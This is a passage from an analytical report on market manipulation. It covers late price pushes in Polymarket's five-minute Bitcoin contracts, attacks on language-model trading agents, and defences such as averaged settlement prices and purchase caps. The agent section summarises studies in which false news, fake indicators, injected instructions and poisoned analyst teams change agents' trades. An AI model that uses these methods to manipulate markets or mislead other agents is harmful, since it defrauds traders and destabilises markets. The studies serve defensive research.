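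In this example, 73% of the ordinary buyers' loss goes to the market maker on the prediction market, which charges 50 cents for shares worth 48 cents on average. It cannot charge less, because "down" shares would then be just as cheap, and anyone could buy one of each for under $1 and collect $1. The manipulator takes part in only 4% of contracts, so the manipulator's profit accounts for about 7% of the loss and the cost of the pushes for 20%.

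The manipulation makes the closing price less informative, but an ordinary measure of market quality would not show this. Orders from people who know the asset's value move the price less, and the manipulator sometimes takes the place of such a person at the close. Yet the spot market looks more liquid, because a late purchase raises the spot price by 0.27 instead of 0.30, and the prediction market has no gap between its buying and selling prices.

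This is the opposite of Hanson and Oprea's result, in which a manipulator's unpredictable trading makes research more profitable and so improves accuracy. The results differ partly because Dai and colleagues assume a fixed share of informed traders, so nobody can respond to easier profits by doing more research. That assumption suits a five-minute contract better than an election, because five minutes leaves little time for research.

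A longer contract reduces the manipulator's profit because a push can change the result only when the price is already close to the strike. With the same 30% share of informed orders, one push is decisive in 50% of cases after one ordinary order, 34% after three and 10% after fifteen. The manipulator in the model can still move the price by the same amount, but this changes the result less often. Higher volatility also reduces the profit, because early orders move the price further from the strike.

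### Bitcoin's last ten seconds

Polymarket launched five-minute Bitcoin contracts on 12 February 2026. Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance during the first 56 days of these contracts, about 16,000 in all, with trading over 100 days in 2025, before Polymarket listed any such short contracts. They used Binance because its price stays within about 0.025% of the oracle's, and the two prices end on the same side of the strike about 85% of the time.

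After the launch, the gap between purchases and sales was about 50% larger in the last ten seconds before each close, relative to the rest of the five minutes. Price moves in those seconds were 15% larger. About a tenth of the average move reversed within the next ten seconds, whereas in 2025 there was no reversal. A price move caused by real news should last, so the reversal suggests that trades were made for another reason.

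The prediction market on Polymarket is small compared with the Bitcoin market on Binance. In the median five-minute period, traders exchanged about 105,000 shares on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. But Bitcoin ended half of those periods within 0.066% of its starting price, so a small push near the end could often change which side won.

The bursts were largest when a push to the price was most likely to change the outcome. In about 6% of contracts, an "up" share still cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close. In these contracts, the surge in one-sided trading was about 3.9 times as large as in the others, and a quarter of the price move reversed. Market makers on Binance left about 19% more depth in the order book at these times, as the model predicts. Market makers on Polymarket, who would have been selling to the manipulator, withdrew about 64% of their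 depth.

Dai and colleagues then looked for individual contracts that had probably been manipulated. They divided the net order flow on Binance in the last ten seconds by its typical size earlier in the same five minutes. They labelled the top tenth, 1,613 contracts, as manipulated. In each of these, the final flow was at least 16 times its typical size. The measure does not use Polymarket's prices or the contract's result, so the comparison below is not circular. The underdog is the side that traders, ten seconds before the close, thought less likely to win.

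| Price of the favourite | Underdog wins, ordinary contracts | Underdog wins, large burst in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 41% | 65% |
| 60–70 cents | 29% | 68% |
| 70–80 cents | 18% | 54% |
| 80–90 cents | 9% | 54% |
| 90 cents or more | 1% | 34% |

The bottom row contains 304 contracts with a burst against the favourite. Someone who bought underdog shares at under 10 cents and won a third of the time would, on average, more than triple their stake, before the cost of pushing the price.

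The table is still weaker evidence of intent than the comparison suggests. Any large purchase raises the price, and news in the last ten seconds would cause both heavy buying and surprise wins for the underdog. The cut-off also labels a tenth of contracts as manipulated regardless of what traders did. The score is relative to a contract's usual flow, so one large honest order in a quiet period can score highly. This may partly explain why 44% of the labelled contracts fell on weekends, against 27% of the rest. The stronger evidence is that the bursts began with the contract, were concentrated in undecided cases and partly reversed.

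### Who gained and who lost

Dai and colleagues calculated each wallet's profit from Polymarket's public records. They called a wallet a manipulator if it had traded in at least five of the labelled contracts and made at least $2,000 on them in total. They classed a remaining wallet as a market maker if it mostly waited for others to trade with it, averaged at least 50 trades per contract and usually ended with nearly equal numbers of "up" and "down" shares. They classed all other wallets as retail.

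| Group | Wallets | Result in 1,613 labelled contracts | Result in 14,460 other contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulators | 821 | +$8.2 million | +$0.1 million |
| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | +$3.1 million |
| Retail and others | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

Retail traders lost an average of $4,715 per labelled contract and $221 per ordinary one. The manipulators' profits are calculated before deducting fees or whatever they spent on Binance.

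This method's weakness is that it selects wallets by their winnings. Gains in these contracts come from other holders' losses, so grouping the biggest winners guarantees a loss for the rest. Some of the 821 may simply have been lucky, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, and others may have held the winning side while someone else paid to push the price. The group's failure to profit in ordinary contracts does not establish skill in manipulation, because lucky wallets would show the same pattern if they weren't selected for their results there. A fairer test would choose the wallets in one month and measure their profits in the next under the same settlement rule. The $8.2 million is best read as a rough estimate of what changed hands, and 821 as the number of wallets that fit a profile.

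The results also support only part of the model. In the model, the market maker collects the largest share of ordinary buyers' losses, but market makers on Polymarket lost money in the labelled contracts. Unlike the model's market maker, real ones can withdraw their orders when they expect a push.

### Whether the bursts were hedging

A late purchase on Binance can have an innocent explanation. A market maker that has sold many "up" shares loses money if Bitcoin rises, and it can protect itself by buying Bitcoin. In doing so, it might unintentionally push the price over the strike.

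The sums are large enough to take this seriously. A typical five-minute move of 0.066% corresponds to a ten-second move of around 0.02%. If the odds are even with ten seconds left, a 0.01% rise therefore adds roughly 22 percentage points to the chance that "up" wins. Market makers as a group were short about 1,350 "up" shares then, so the rise would cost them about $300, and they would need around $3 million of Bitcoin to offset it. The burst that Dai and colleagues report was about $1.7 million.

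Their reply rests partly on timing. The market makers' exposure grew steadily over the five minutes, yet net purchases on Binance were still close to zero after 215 seconds. By the same arithmetic, a careful hedger in an undecided contract would have held about $1 million of Bitcoin by then. The reply also rests on contracts that looked settled. When one side costs more than 90 cents, a small move in Bitcoin hardly changes the value of a share, so a market maker has almost nothing to hedge. In those contracts, a burst against the favourite overturned the expected result 34% of the time.

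Hedging may still explain some late trading in undecided contracts, particularly by firms that wait until the end to save on fees. It is a poor explanation for bursts of trading in contracts whose outcome looked settled, unless Bitcoin had already moved back towards the strike in the last few seconds for some other reason.

### Baited bots and beaten holders

The XRP bots and the Bitcoin losers lost money because of the same settlement rule, but only the bots were demonstrably baited. They sold because the account had raised the share price. If nobody had moved the price of XRP, the sellers would have profited, because the shares would have expired worthless and they would have kept the $36,960 that the account had paid.

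The predictable rule in the Bitcoin contracts was the settlement rule, which paid one side when the oracle's price reached a known level at a known second. The manipulation therefore worked without any trader reacting to it. A person who bought a "down" share for good reasons and then left the screen lost as much per share as a bot that bought at the same price. The retail group surely includes bots, but the data do not show that a false signal prompted them to trade.

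The owner of a baited bot can change its rule, for example to stop it selling to a buyer who keeps paying more while the evidence points the other way. The market makers in the Bitcoin contracts seem to have made a similar adjustment when they withdrew their orders before undecided closes, and they lost an average of only $381 per labelled contract. But no trading rule protects a share that someone already holds when a manipulator pushes the live price, so protecting it requires a better contract.

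### Longer contracts and averaged prices

Dai and colleagues also tested Polymarket's 15-minute Bitcoin contract, which uses the same oracle as the five-minute contract and was the most heavily traded up-or-down contract before the five-minute version appeared. Because trading often clusters at quarter-hours, they compared quarter-hour closes with other five-minute marks before and after the 15-minute contract launched. Order flow in the last ten seconds rose by about 7%, compared with 50% for the five-minute contract, and they found no larger price moves and no reversal.

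A fifteen-minute length did not protect the XRP contract, however. XRP's market was much thinner than Bitcoin's, and $1 million was enough to move the price further than it had drifted in ten minutes. A safe length depends on how far an asset's price normally moves in that time compared with how far a manipulator can afford to push it.

The alternative is to settle on a time-weighted average price. In a 60-second average, a push that lasts ten seconds gets only one sixth of the weight. Unchained reported that the first version of the study mainly recommended longer contracts. On 30 July 2026, two weeks after Bloomberg covered the findings, Polymarket announced that it would average the price instead. It began with a 30-second average for the five-minute contract on 7 August and moved to 60 seconds on 14 August. The rules of a Bitcoin contract that closed on 20 August, shown on the market-tracking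 site Orrery, list Chainlink's 60-second average as the source.

Dai and colleagues compared 79 days before the switch with 79 days under the 60-second rule. The increases in the table are relative to 2025, before the contracts existed.

| | 12 February – 8 April | 20 May – 6 August | 14 August – 31 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement price | single price | single price | 60-second average |
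| Increase in last-ten-second order flow | 50% | 30% | 13% |
| Increase in last-ten-second price moves | 15% | 7% | none |
| Underdog wins against a favourite at 90 cents or more, with a burst | 34% | 27% | 2.5% |
| Same, without a burst | 1% | 0.7% | 2% |

The extra order flow in undecided contracts and the reversal after the close also disappeared. Dai and colleagues looked for manipulators who had switched to pushing the price throughout the minute and found little sign of them. Some trading had moved into the earlier part of the averaging window, but it did not concentrate in undecided contracts.

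Underdog wins were partly bound to fall, since averaging weakens the effect of any late burst of trading, honest or not. The change on Binance is more informative, because traders with real news about Bitcoin have no reason to care how Polymarket calculates its settlement price. Most of the extra late trading must therefore have come from people who did care. The change does not distinguish manipulators from hedgers, because hedgers also have less to offset in the last seconds of an averaged contract.

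Winnings also collapsed. The same profit test, applied to the 79 days before the switch, identified 921 wallets that had together made $7.4 million on the labelled contracts. Over the next 79 days those wallets made $8,000 on such contracts, or about $6 each time, down from $3,168. Some of the fall would have happened without the switch, because wallets chosen for past winnings include lucky ones. But 598 of the 921 stopped trading the contract altogether, which is consistent with traders leaving because their method no longer worked, though short-lived accounts are common on such sites.

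Newer contracts on other assets use some of these protections. CME Group's hourly contracts settle on a volume-weighted average price over the last 30 seconds or the last minute. US regulators approved Nasdaq's binary options on the Nasdaq-100 index in April 2026. These run for at least a week and settle on the price set in the closing auction, which combines many traders' orders. Kalshi, meanwhile, extended its 15-minute contracts to gold and silver in August.

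Settling on a 60-second average price would probably not have stopped the XRP trade. The purchase on Binance came two minutes before the close, and if the price stayed up until then, the whole average would have been taken at the higher price. A ten-minute average would have helped much more, because XRP spent most of that time below its starting price.

Dai and colleagues also suggest limiting the size of positions, which reduces the manipulator's profit instead of raising the cost. At an average price of 48 cents, 10,000 "up" shares could have earned at most $5,200, less than the $6,200 the push cost. A trader could get around the limit by spreading the shares over several wallets.

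## Language-model trading agents, 2025–2026

The bots that lost money on the XRP contract sold because their formula made the shares look overpriced, and the formula did not account for why someone kept buying. A language model can account for this by weighing a jump in price against the news and the time left to trade. Svend Egil Larsen worked out the rule in Timber Hill's program from a few trades, but an outsider cannot do that with a language model. But most agents combine the model's judgement with fixed exits, and they read news as well as prices, which gives a manipulator more ways to influence them.

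### How agents reach the market

Retail brokers opened their systems to language-model agents in 2026. Robinhood now lets customers connect outside agents to their accounts (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Fake News, Real Crashes*), and Interactive Brokers and Public.com have introduced similar services. Robinhood's agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a model use tools run by someone else. Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agent accounts by September 2026, according to an earlier paper by Wang and Saxena, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026). This figure does not measure how much the accounts trade.

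In Nof1's Alpha Arena contest, each of the six models received fresh market data every two to three minutes and could buy, sell short, hold or close a position in any of six cryptocurrencies. They received no news in the first season. The models' stops were public, so anyone could have tried to push a price far enough to trigger one.

Claude held 0.62 bitcoin, worth about $67,000, with a stop 1.5% below its entry price. A manipulator who pushed the price down to the stop, bought all of Claude's bitcoin there and resold it at Claude's entry price would have made about $1,030 before costs. To do this, the manipulator would have had to move the price of a contract in which Hyperliquid's traders held positions on about 25,459 bitcoin, some 41,000 times Claude's position. Nof1's statement that the models faced "real counterparties trying to outsmart them" is a general description of live markets,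 not a report that anyone targeted the stops. The possible gain would be much larger if thousands of accounts held the same position with the same stop, or if the coin were thinly traded.

Claude's plan for its XRP position would also become void if bitcoin fell below $105,000, so a drop in bitcoin's price could have led Claude to sell XRP.

### What an agent reads and returns

For their October 2026 study, Wang and Saxena built an agent to represent the usual design. The agent is 130 lines of code around a single request to GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. The request contains recent prices, the account's position and buying power, news, and technical indicators, which are formulas that summarise past prices, such as moving averages. They instruct the model to follow trends and hold one position at a time. It answers with buy, sell or hold, a number of shares, and prices for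 a profit target and a stop. Wang and Saxena chose a small model because news loses its trading value within minutes, and a slower model would act too late.

An agent's stop-loss does not always become an order. In Alpha Arena, exchange software carried out the stops. Wang and Saxena examined the published code of seven academic trading agents for their September paper and found that none enforced a stop outside the model. Neither a manipulator trying to force a sale nor an owner seeking protection can rely on a stop that depends on the model.

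The slow pace of these agents protects them from some kinds of manipulation. A round of Michael Coscia's spoofing lasted about two-thirds of a second. The inputs Nof1 lists are mid prices, volume, indicators and a few other market figures, not waiting orders, so false orders placed behind the best bid would not have reached its models. A false order that changed the mid price would have affected them only if it was still there at the software's next reading. Real trades that pushed the price for several minutes would reach them and also change the indicators, which are calculated from the price.

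Agents with the same model and inputs are likely to trade together. As a check on their experiment, Wang and Saxena repeated 150 decisions without any false news and with some randomness in the model's answers. The agent chose the same action and number of shares every time. A thousand copies that read the same data at the same moment would presumably place about a thousand identical orders. Similarly, nearly half the active agents in the contest described by Barton and colleagues bought the same token within an hour.

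Different models trade less uniformly. The six in Alpha Arena had the same prompt and data, but Claude rarely sold short, while Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so far more often. Small changes to the prompt also altered the models' behaviour, so owners who write their own instructions may have agents that trade differently. It is hard to know how varied the agents in real markets are because, as Wang and Saxena point out, developers keep profitable ones private. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the chair of the SEC 13 questions about AI trading agents, some of them about herding.

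### False reports and false instructions

Wang and Saxena's October study tested what someone could achieve by publishing text that an agent reads. They took one day's decisions on 15 large and mid-sized American companies, added a false item to the agent's input, and counted the attack as successful whenever the action or the number of shares changed. Further tests brought the total to about 10,000 decisions. They compared false information with prompt injection, in which the added text gives the model instructions.

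| Added to the agent's input | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| False report of a company event | 79% |
| False panel of indicators | 65% |
| Several sources that appear to agree | 62% |
| One-sided selection of evidence | 53% |
| Claim that market mood has changed | 51% |
| All false information | 62% |
| Injected instructions | 14% |

The agent mostly ignored instructions that conflicted with its own. False news did not conflict with them, because the agent had been told to act on news. Some injected instructions tried to misuse tools the agent did not have, and excluding these raises the 14% to 16%.

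False news can mislead a language-model agent but would not affect a bot that buys whenever a price crosses a set level, because the bot does not read news. The agent did not check the claims it read. One false claim changed every decision when it was worded like a news report, but changed none after Wang and Saxena removed that wording. The agent did distinguish between companies, and false news about one changed decisions about another only 7% of the time.

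The false indicator panel changed 91% of decisions when the agent had been about to hold, and 12% when it had been about to buy. Wang and Saxena explain that the panel could give the agent a reason to trade when it had none, but could not override a purchase that the real indicators supported. The two groups contained different companies, ten in the first and five in the second, so other differences between the companies may explain part of the gap. An agent with no plan to trade may still be an easier target for a price push, but the panel is an imperfect stand-in for a push because it contradicted the real indicators in the same request, whereas a push changes them.

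Larger models were only partly better at resisting manipulation. Five of the most effective attacks changed 65% of decisions by GPT-4o-mini, 44% by the larger GPT-4o, and 45% by GPT-5, which reasons before it answers. GPT-4o rejected the false indicator panel every time, apparently because the panel contradicted the other data. GPT-5 accepted it 60% of the time, though that figure comes from only 15 decisions. The agent's caution setting made a larger difference than the choice of model. In a separate test on five companies, false news changed 70% of decisions in aggressive mode and 28% in conservative mode.

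One test suggests that some apparent scepticism comes from remembering the hoax. For their September paper, Wang and Saxena replayed old hoaxes to newer models, including a false report of explosions at the White House that hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. When the report named Barack Obama, Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in 28% of cases, and in most of the others it mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. When the researchers replaced his name with "the President", it sold in 96% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna almost always held in this test, usually because the report needed confirmation, but it sold on a fake company press release.

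To profit from changing an agent's decision, whoever published the false item would have to trade against the agent's orders. In a replay of two months of prices for six companies, each successful false item led an account with $20,000 of buying power to trade about $16,000 of shares, but a single forced trade made little difference to the account's results.

### Fixed steps and teams of agents

Some developers restrict the model to a fixed sequence of steps, while others let it choose its own tools. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) compared the two designs over one month of prices for about 100 Nasdaq companies. The agent that chose its own tools earned 11.6% with genuine news, 7.8% without news and 5.3% with fabricated news. It also put up to 77% of its money into a single stock.

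The fixed-step agent earned 5.8% with the fabricated news and never put more than about 19% into one share. Yan and colleagues conclude that the fixed sequence partly shielded it. They do not report how the same agent performed in that test with genuine news or none, and in their other tests its undisturbed runs earned only about 1%. The evidence that the agent made smaller bets is therefore stronger than the evidence that the fixed sequence protected its profits. The agent did far worse when the researchers falsified its reported holdings. It kept selling shares that it no longer had and lost 61%. A manipulator in the market could not falsify those records, because doing so requires access to the agent's software.

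Other developers divide the work among several models. In October, Wang and Saxena sent the same five false items through three kinds of team, using eight companies.

| Structure | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One agent | 75% |
| Three analysts, who debate before a trader decides | 74% |
| News analyst, then risk reviewer, then trader | 28% |
| Three analysts, then a model that combines their reports, then trader | 9% |

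The false story appeared in at least one team member's output in every run, even when the trader ignored it. The successful teams gave the trader a cautious summary that compared the story with the other evidence. In the debate, the analysts repeated the story to one another until they seemed to agree on it.

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, found no team structure that was safe in every case. They tested four kinds of team on four American technology companies and bitcoin during the first quarter of 2026, and counted how often an attack produced the trade the attacker wanted when the team would otherwise have done something else. In one test, a tenth of the articles the news analyst read were false. When three analysts built on GPT-4.1 decided by majority vote, the attack succeeded in 0.7% of cases where the attacker wanted a sale and 44% where the attacker wanted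 a purchase. On about 45% of the days in the purchase group, at least one other analyst already wanted to buy, so one misled analyst was enough for a majority. When false information reached two of the three analysts, the purchase rate rose to 69%.

On average, all four kinds of team resisted attacks meant to trigger a purchase better than a single agent did, with both models. But none helped if the attacker controlled the last member to decide. In a separate test, adding text to the input of a risk manager with the final say made it choose the attacker's trade in more than 95% of cases. A typical successful attack of that kind left the account's value unchanged, often because the account could not make the trade, such as a sale of shares it did not own.

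Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, added hostile social media posts about Apple to an agent's feed and measured the effect on returns over November 2021. They varied the share of false posts from 15% to 75%. A single agent lost 5.2 to 6.2 percentage points of return, while a team with separate analysts for social media, news and company accounts lost 0.6 to 4.4 points. The loss was at most 1.3 points when one coordinator looked for positive evidence and another for negative evidence before a third combined their views. Posts that were randomly positive or negative did little harm. The results fell in broadly the same order with a second model, but the test covered only one company in one month.

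The agent teams received their information differently, which may explain why these results seem to conflict on the value of debate. Wang and Saxena's analysts all read the same feed. In Sua and colleagues' agent team, only the social media analyst saw the false posts, so the other two had independent evidence to weigh against them. A price push is probably closer to Wang and Saxena's case, because every analyst who looks at the market sees the same price, and journalists and social media users often explain a price move after it happens.

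### Prices as the bait

In a September paper, Wang and Saxena gave three models 108 market situations, three times each, to test how they react to prices without false text. In each situation, the model held 300 shares of a large company whose share price had changed by between −6% and +6% in the last five minutes. Half of the situations also included an unconfirmed report of an SEC investigation. With the report, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time, usually the whole holding.

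Without the report, the models behaved differently from one another. Luna never traded, however far the price had moved. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if its holding was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired the shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money. Someone who knows which model an agent uses could therefore estimate how it will respond, even though nobody wrote down a rule. Luna would be a poor target for a price push, while DeepSeek would sell a losing holding after a 6% fall almost as reliably as a stop-loss order.

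*TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added false signals to recorded crypto prices and scored 12 models out of 100 on a combination of profit, risk and the share of winning trades. One version of the data contained misleading patterns aimed at common trading rules, such as those based on two moving averages crossing. Seven models scored between 32 and 34 on every version, probably because they hardly traded. Three others traded actively, and their scores varied by less than 2.5 points. GPT-4o scored slightly higher with the misleading patterns than without them.

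Random noise caused the largest fall. Gemma 3 27B, a small Google model, dropped from 62.7 on the original prices to 34.2 when the researchers added random price changes and bursts of volume. Its overall score implies an average of about 55 on the versions with deliberate false patterns. Each model completed only a handful of crypto tasks, so differences of a few points mean little. The test also used recorded prices, so the agents' trades did not affect them and nobody could profit.

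In another TradeTrap test, a compromised data tool reported that Microsoft and Apple shares had each fallen by about 60%. The agent treated this as a bargain and spent 78% of its cash on them. The next day the tool reported a full recovery, and the agent sold everything. A stop-loss rule would have sold during the fall, so a manipulator would have to move the price in opposite directions to get the same trade from the two designs. No trader could push Microsoft down by 60%, but Avraham Eisenberg raised the price of the much smaller MNGO token about thirteenfold in half an hour.

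All of these experiments change what the agent reads. Wang and Saxena's October study excludes spoofing, which they describe as an attack on the workings of the exchange, not on the agent's reasoning. That distinction is hard to maintain for an agent that reads prices, because a false order that shifts the mid price, or a trade that shifts the last price, changes the numbers the model reads. None of the experiments described here has a manipulator place orders or trades to mislead a working language-model agent. Spoofers fooled learning traders in earlier simulations, but those traders used statistical formulas.

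The closest case is a simulated market in Wang and Saxena's September paper, where other people's trades trigger the agents. Other traders buy when the price is below a share's $100 value and sell when it is above. Each agent holds 300 shares and decides every four minutes, following probabilities that the researchers measured in the 108 situations rather than consulting a live model. Without agents, a program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. With 300 agents that behave like DeepSeek, the price falls by at least 5% in 94% of runs. Agents that behave like Luna do not change the result.

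The program sells for reasons unrelated to manipulation and does not buy the shares back, so the simulation does not show whether a manipulator could make money this way. It does suggest that triggering the agents by selling would be expensive, because the program has to sell more shares than the 90,000 that all 300 agents own. A false headline requires no shares, and with only 200 DeepSeek agents it causes a fall of at least 5% in 92% of runs.

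The researchers also gave 400 agents an automatic stop-loss that sold their shares after a 3% loss, then subjected the market to the headline, the selling program and a larger crash, using all three models' behaviour. In 400 of 450 runs the price fell by more than half, because each sale pushed other agents to their own stops. Without the stop-loss, when agents relied on the model's own judgement, the average fall in the worst combination was about 17%. In a real market, accounts that had bought at different prices would have stops at different levels, which should soften the effect.

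## Defences for agents that act on public prices

A false price signal is profitable only when the expected gain from an agent's reaction exceeds the cost of producing the signal. The agent's designer decides how strongly it reacts. The exchange affects the cost of a false signal by deciding what traders can see and how contracts settle. Regulators can punish manipulators, keep easily manipulated contracts off the market, and require brokers to limit what an agent may do.

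### Capping the agent's purchases

In the 800-share example, a manipulator spends 8,015 on shares in a thin market, then sells them to a bot at an average of 10.30 or to other buyers at 9.85. Selling all 800 to other buyers would lose 135. Each share sold to the bot instead brings in 0.45 more, so the manipulator has to sell the bot 135 / 0.45 = 300 shares to break even. If the bot's designer caps its purchases below 300, the manipulator loses money.

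| Most the bot will buy | Sale to the bot | Sale to others | Total | Manipulator's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 shares | 8,240 | 0 | 8,240 | gain of 225 |
| 500 shares | 5,150 | 2,955 | 8,105 | gain of 90 |
| 300 shares | 3,090 | 4,925 | 8,015 | 0 |
| 100 shares | 1,030 | 6,895 | 7,925 | loss of 90 |

In general, the cap should stay below C / m, where C is what the bait costs when nobody reacts and m is the extra amount the bot pays per share. The table keeps both prices fixed. In practice, a bot that bought less would push the price up less and pay under 10.30, which hurts the manipulator. Other buyers would pay more than 9.85 for a smaller remainder, which helps the manipulator. A designer who cannot measure these effects should set the cap well under 300.

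The cap reduces the bot's profit on genuine signals. If good news took the share to 11.00, a bot that had bought 800 shares at 10.30 would gain 560, and a bot that had bought 300 would gain 210. A capped bot can still lose money to a manipulator who misjudges it and tries anyway. The cap protects mainly by making manipulation unprofitable, so it works best when outsiders know about it.

A cap on order size gives less protection when the false signal is cheap to produce. If the false orders cost 15 instead of 135, the cap would have to be 33 shares. A cap also fails when many bots share a trigger, since three bots capped at 100 shares each buy 300 in total. A bot that may buy again two minutes later needs a limit on its total purchases as well as on each order.

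No cap on the bot's purchases will deter a manipulator who earns enough elsewhere. If the manipulator also holds a contract that pays 200 when the share touches 10.10, the push makes 65 even if the bot buys nothing. Avraham Eisenberg was in this position when he raised the price of MNGO, because he profited by borrowing against his futures.

The case for a cap rests mostly on this arithmetic. There is some live evidence from Hyperliquid's vault, but it is discouraging. After the JELLY episode, the exchange limited how much of the vault's money could go into failing positions, yet the vault still lost $4.9 million on POPCAT eight months later.

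A cap set as a fixed number of shares goes out of date as a market becomes busier or quieter, so a designer can set it as a percentage of displayed depth instead. But the displayed depth may be false. The POPCAT trader's $20 million of buy orders made that market look deep until they disappeared. Using the lowest depth of the past several minutes would make the estimate harder to inflate, though an order that stayed in place throughout would still count.

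### Checking what a signal would cost to fake

Before letting the agent act on a signal, the designer can also estimate what it would cost someone to produce it. A price rise caused by buying 200 shares is poor evidence for buying 800. Order-book imbalance is even weaker evidence, because a spoofer can create it with orders that never trade. A simultaneous rise on several deep exchanges is more convincing, because a manipulator would have to buy on most of them to fake it.

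The bots that sold "up" shares on XRP could have made a similar calculation. The buyer stood to gain $40,040 by spending about $6,200 to push up the price. Polymarket's public ledger showed the account's growing holdings, so a bot could have noticed that one holder had good reason to move the price of XRP. A buyer could have evaded this check by spreading the shares over many wallets.

Comparing prices across venues helps only when those prices are hard to move. On Election Day in 2012, a program that compared Intrade with Betfair would have seen that the news favoured Obama. Mango's three exchanges were all thinly traded, so comparing them revealed nothing. The second market may even be the source of the false signal. In the Lebental case, the CFTC found that false orders in Treasury futures were meant to move the price of the bonds.

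Data firms sell blended prices as a remedy, and their claims need checking. McCarthy, whose employer Kaiko sells such a blend, argues that having to push several exchanges at once raises the cost "exponentially" and makes a $1 million attempt uneconomic. But the costs of moving each exchange simply add together. If moving XRP on Binance cost $6,200, moving it on five equally deep exchanges would cost about $31,000, and the trader's shares would still have gained $40,040. The trader would have needed an 88% chance of success instead of 56%, which is a strong deterrent but does not rule out an attack.

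Kaiko's XRP price draws on Crypto.com, Gemini, Kraken, LMAX and Bitstamp. All five are smaller than Binance, so moving their prices might cost less. McCarthy's evidence is that Kaiko's Bitcoin price held up when one exchange's price collapsed in October 2025, but this does not show whether Kaiko's prices would withstand deliberate manipulation.

An agent can also wait to see whether a price lasts. A program that waited ten minutes would have ignored the sudden fall in the Bush contract in 2004, which reversed within minutes. Waiting would not have helped on Manifold, where more than two-thirds of the average push remained after a month. Waiting also makes the agent slower to act on real news, which can lose its trading value within minutes.

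### Unpredictable triggers, private exits and thin hours

Hiding or varying the trigger does little by itself, because a manipulator can keep buying until the bot responds. Suppose again that each 100 shares traded move the price by 0.05 from a starting point of 10.00, and that a bot buys 200 shares when the price reaches its trigger. With the trigger at 10.10, a manipulator who trades in lots of 100 needs 200 shares and gains 10. With the trigger at 10.20, the manipulator buys 400 shares for 4,050, waits for the bot to buy, sells them for 4,070 and gains 20. If the bot picks one of these levels at random, the manipulator gains 15 on average, more than if the trigger were always 10.10.

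The higher trigger forces the manipulator to risk more money. In a real market, traders who thought the share was worth 10.00 would also sell as the price rose, making a long push more expensive than it is here.

Adding random changes to a quoting rule does not necessarily reduce losses to manipulation. The traders who exploited Timber Hill's program gained in proportion to the size of its price steps, so random steps with the same average size would have cost the firm just as much over time.

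Ignoring some signals makes a bot a worse target, but buying less on every signal works just as well. In the 800-share example, a bot that ignores half the signals and buys 600 shares on the rest gives the manipulator the same average result as one that always buys 300. The closest experiment gave learning traders random price offsets but did not vary what triggers a trade.

There is a stronger case for keeping exit levels private. A designer can keep the stop in the agent's own software and send an order only when the price reaches it, so nobody can read it in advance. This would have denied traders at HSBC and RBS the information they used against their clients. The stop then works only if the software is running when the price falls, and ordinary code has to enforce it because a language model may not stick to the original level. The level should also avoid the area just beyond round numbers,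 where Osler found that stop-loss orders cluster. The bank cases are evidence from real trading that insiders attack stops they can see, but they do not measure how much a hidden stop saves.

Because Hyperliquid's rules and balances are public, a trader there cannot hide a liquidation threshold and can only move it further from the current price. With $4,000 behind a $10,000 position instead of $1,000, the deposit lasts until the price has fallen by 40%.

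An agent can also avoid the hours when moving the price costs least. Dai and colleagues found that 56% of the Bitcoin contracts they labelled as manipulated closed in the overnight window, compared with 40% of the others. At those rates, staying out overnight would have cut the share of labelled contracts a trader faced from 10% to about 7.5%, but the trader would have given up more than 40% of all contracts. The benefit may be even smaller, because their score compares the final burst with a contract's usual flow and so is more likely to flag contracts in quiet periods. If many honest traders avoided the same hours, trading in those hours would become even thinner.

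### What an exchange can change

Most exchanges match orders continuously, which rewards programs for reacting first and discourages them from checking the signal. In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions, for example every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect orders during each interval, keep them hidden, and match them all at one price. A program would gain little from being a thousandth of a second faster, so it could use that time to check the signal.

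The auctions would also make spoofing riskier. Other traders would see a false order only after it had been through an auction, where it could have traded. A round of Michael Coscia's spoofing lasted about two-thirds of a second, long enough for six auctions. Navinder Sarao's orders would have been less likely to trade because they were several levels away from the best price.

Budish and his colleagues proposed frequent auctions to end the race for speed, so any protection the auctions give against bait is a by-product. Auctions that open and close the trading day are common, but they do not show whether frequent auctions would protect a program from bait. An auction also would not stop a manipulator who really buys, as someone did with $1 million of XRP.

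An exchange can hide part of the order book. Wang, Wellman and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik simulated an exchange that published every trade immediately but concealed the best one, two or four prices on each side of the book. A spoofer then had to place its false orders behind the first visible price, further from the best price, and could not see how many genuine orders stood in front of them.

The table shows the combined gains of 64 traders when the spoofer could choose whether to spoof. The spoofer always spoofed when the full order book was visible. Where the search found several stable mixes of strategies, the table shows the range or the separate results.

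| Market | Full book | Best price hidden | Two prices hidden | Four prices hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shocks, large errors | 41,793 | 41,948 | 41,894 | 41,664–41,672 |
| Medium shocks and errors | 41,753–41,777 | 41,890–42,033 | 41,823 | 38,917 or 41,769 |
| Large shocks, small errors | 41,710 | 41,192 or 41,593 | 41,211 | 39,680 |

Hiding the best price ended spoofing in the first market and in three of the four stable mixes in the second. Traders still earned less than in an honest market with a full book, where they earned 42,225 under the first set of conditions. Hiding the best price recovered about a third of what spoofing had cost them there. In the market with large shocks, it did more harm than good because hidden orders were out of date by the time traders saw them. Most differences between the first two columns are under 1%, close to the simulation's margin of error.

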